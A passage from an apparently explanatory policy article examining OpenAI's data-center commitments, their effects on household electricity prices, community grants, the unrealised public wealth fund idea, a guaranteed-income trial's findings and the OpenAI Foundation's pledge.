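A company that pays for its own electricity can also still raise wholesale prices, the effect that households in PJM have felt most. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data centers they have announced for 2030, a total of 38.9 gigawatts. In their model, residential costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase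 and new transmission for 32%, so most of the increase would remain even if data centers paid for every new transmission line.

The model describes a future that may not happen, and its estimate ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather alone. Even if only a quarter of the announced data centers were built, wholesale prices would add 0.67 cents, about 60% of the effect of building them all. Gas plants next to the data centers would reduce the total increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. OpenAI's plan for Milam County would therefore protect other customers better than a promise to pay its bills, although it covers most, but not all, of that campus's needs.

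| How a campus can raise other people's bills | What OpenAI has promised | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| It needs new lines and substations | To pay for the upgrades its demand requires | How to divide the cost of lines that many customers use |
| The utility builds for a campus that never opens | Financial assurances before major spending | How large they will be |
| Its demand raises the wholesale price | New generation or storage at some sites | Whether new supply matches the campus's use hour by hour |
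| Its expected demand raises capacity prices | To use less when power is scarce | Whether the grid operator then buys less capacity |

None of the studies measures the effect of OpenAI's campuses separately, so nobody can yet say whether the company has kept its promise. The yearly reports may help, but a report on a campus's own energy use won't show how the campus affected its neighbors' prices.

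OpenAI published the compact two days after local voters approved about 28 measures against data centers, according to Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*. Most set limits rather than bans. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters chose to require financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks, much like the guarantees OpenAI then offered. OpenAI told Fortune that it had been working on the compact for months. Even so, it needs local permission to build, which gives voters a strong bargaining position.

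OpenAI's direct gifts to these communities are small next to the cost of a campus. OpenAI put $4.8 million into free school meals for all 14,000 students in Effingham County, or about $343 each. A one-gigawatt campus would cost about $50 billion at Stargate's prices, so the grant is around 0.01% of that. A joint commitment with SB Energy adds $6 million for childcare in Pike County, Ohio. The families will notice the difference, but property taxes and electricity rates will matter much more to the counties as a whole.

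OpenAI has asked lawmakers to make some of these protections compulsory for the whole industry, including that developers cover their electricity costs (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Such a law would also bind competitors and partners, and give residents rules they could enforce. Google and Anthropic have made similar promises about electricity, which suggests that the industry now regards such promises as a normal part of building data centers.

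### What became of the wealth fund

OpenAI has been much less specific about sharing AI's profits. In April, its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI's policy agenda firmly supported worker training, AI literacy and affordable access. The agenda listed public wealth funds among the ideas that a "more ambitious" future agenda "contemplates", along with tax reform, portable benefits and safety nets that expand in a crisis.

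No government appears to have created such a fund by early December, and no AI company appears to have put shares into one, though Altman reportedly suggested 5% of leading AI companies' shares. OpenAI has paid for studies of these questions, but their results aren't due until 2027. Large changes to taxes and benefits usually take years, so eight months without a law is not a failure. But OpenAI could give some of its own shares to the public without waiting for Congress or needing an approval like a county building permit.

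OpenAI's higher valuation in November adds little to what such a stake could pay. If a 5% stake paid out 4% of its value each year, each American adult would get about $10 a year instead of $7, compared with about $13,500 in Altman's 2021 plan.

### The cash trial that Altman helped fund

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, tested a payment near that size. It gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020, and gave a control group of 2,000 similar people $50 a month. It assigned people to the groups at random, so later differences in work and income between the groups were very probably effects of the money.

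*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the control group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so they were still nearly $10,000 a year better off.

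Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, or about 16 minutes less per working day, which gives little support to the fear that free money makes people stop working. Their earnings also fell, contrary to the hope that the money would free people to find better jobs. They mostly used the extra time for leisure, which adds nothing to output but may be a real part of an excellent life.

The trial can't show what would happen if everyone received the money. A thousand people spread over two states don't change rents or wages, and nobody's taxes rose to fund the payments. Participants also knew the payments would end after three years, so they had good reason to keep their jobs. A permanent payment to every American adult might reduce work more, and at $12,000 each it would cost $3 trillion a year. If AI did much of the work, people working less would matter less, but they would also be less able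 to replace a lost payment with wages.

### The Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation is the only existing channel that turns OpenAI's success into money for the public. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion, with no deadline. That December, OpenAI announced a first large round of grants, which gave $40.5 million, or 0.16% of the pledge, to 208 community nonprofits in the United States. The grants came only weeks after the recapitalization, so they are a poor guide to how fast the Foundation will spend in later years.

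The Foundation's wealth has grown much faster than that. If it still owns about 22.6% of OpenAI, its stake was worth roughly $280 billion at the November valuation. It can't easily spend that money while OpenAI is unlisted, because it would first have to find private buyers for its stock. Selling would also reduce its share of any later gains.

The Foundation plans to spend the $25 billion on health and on protecting society against AI's risks, not on payments to the public. The pledge equals about $3 for each person on Earth. If it paid for a cure for a common disease, it could be worth far more than that to people who never use ChatGPT, provided they can get the treatment.
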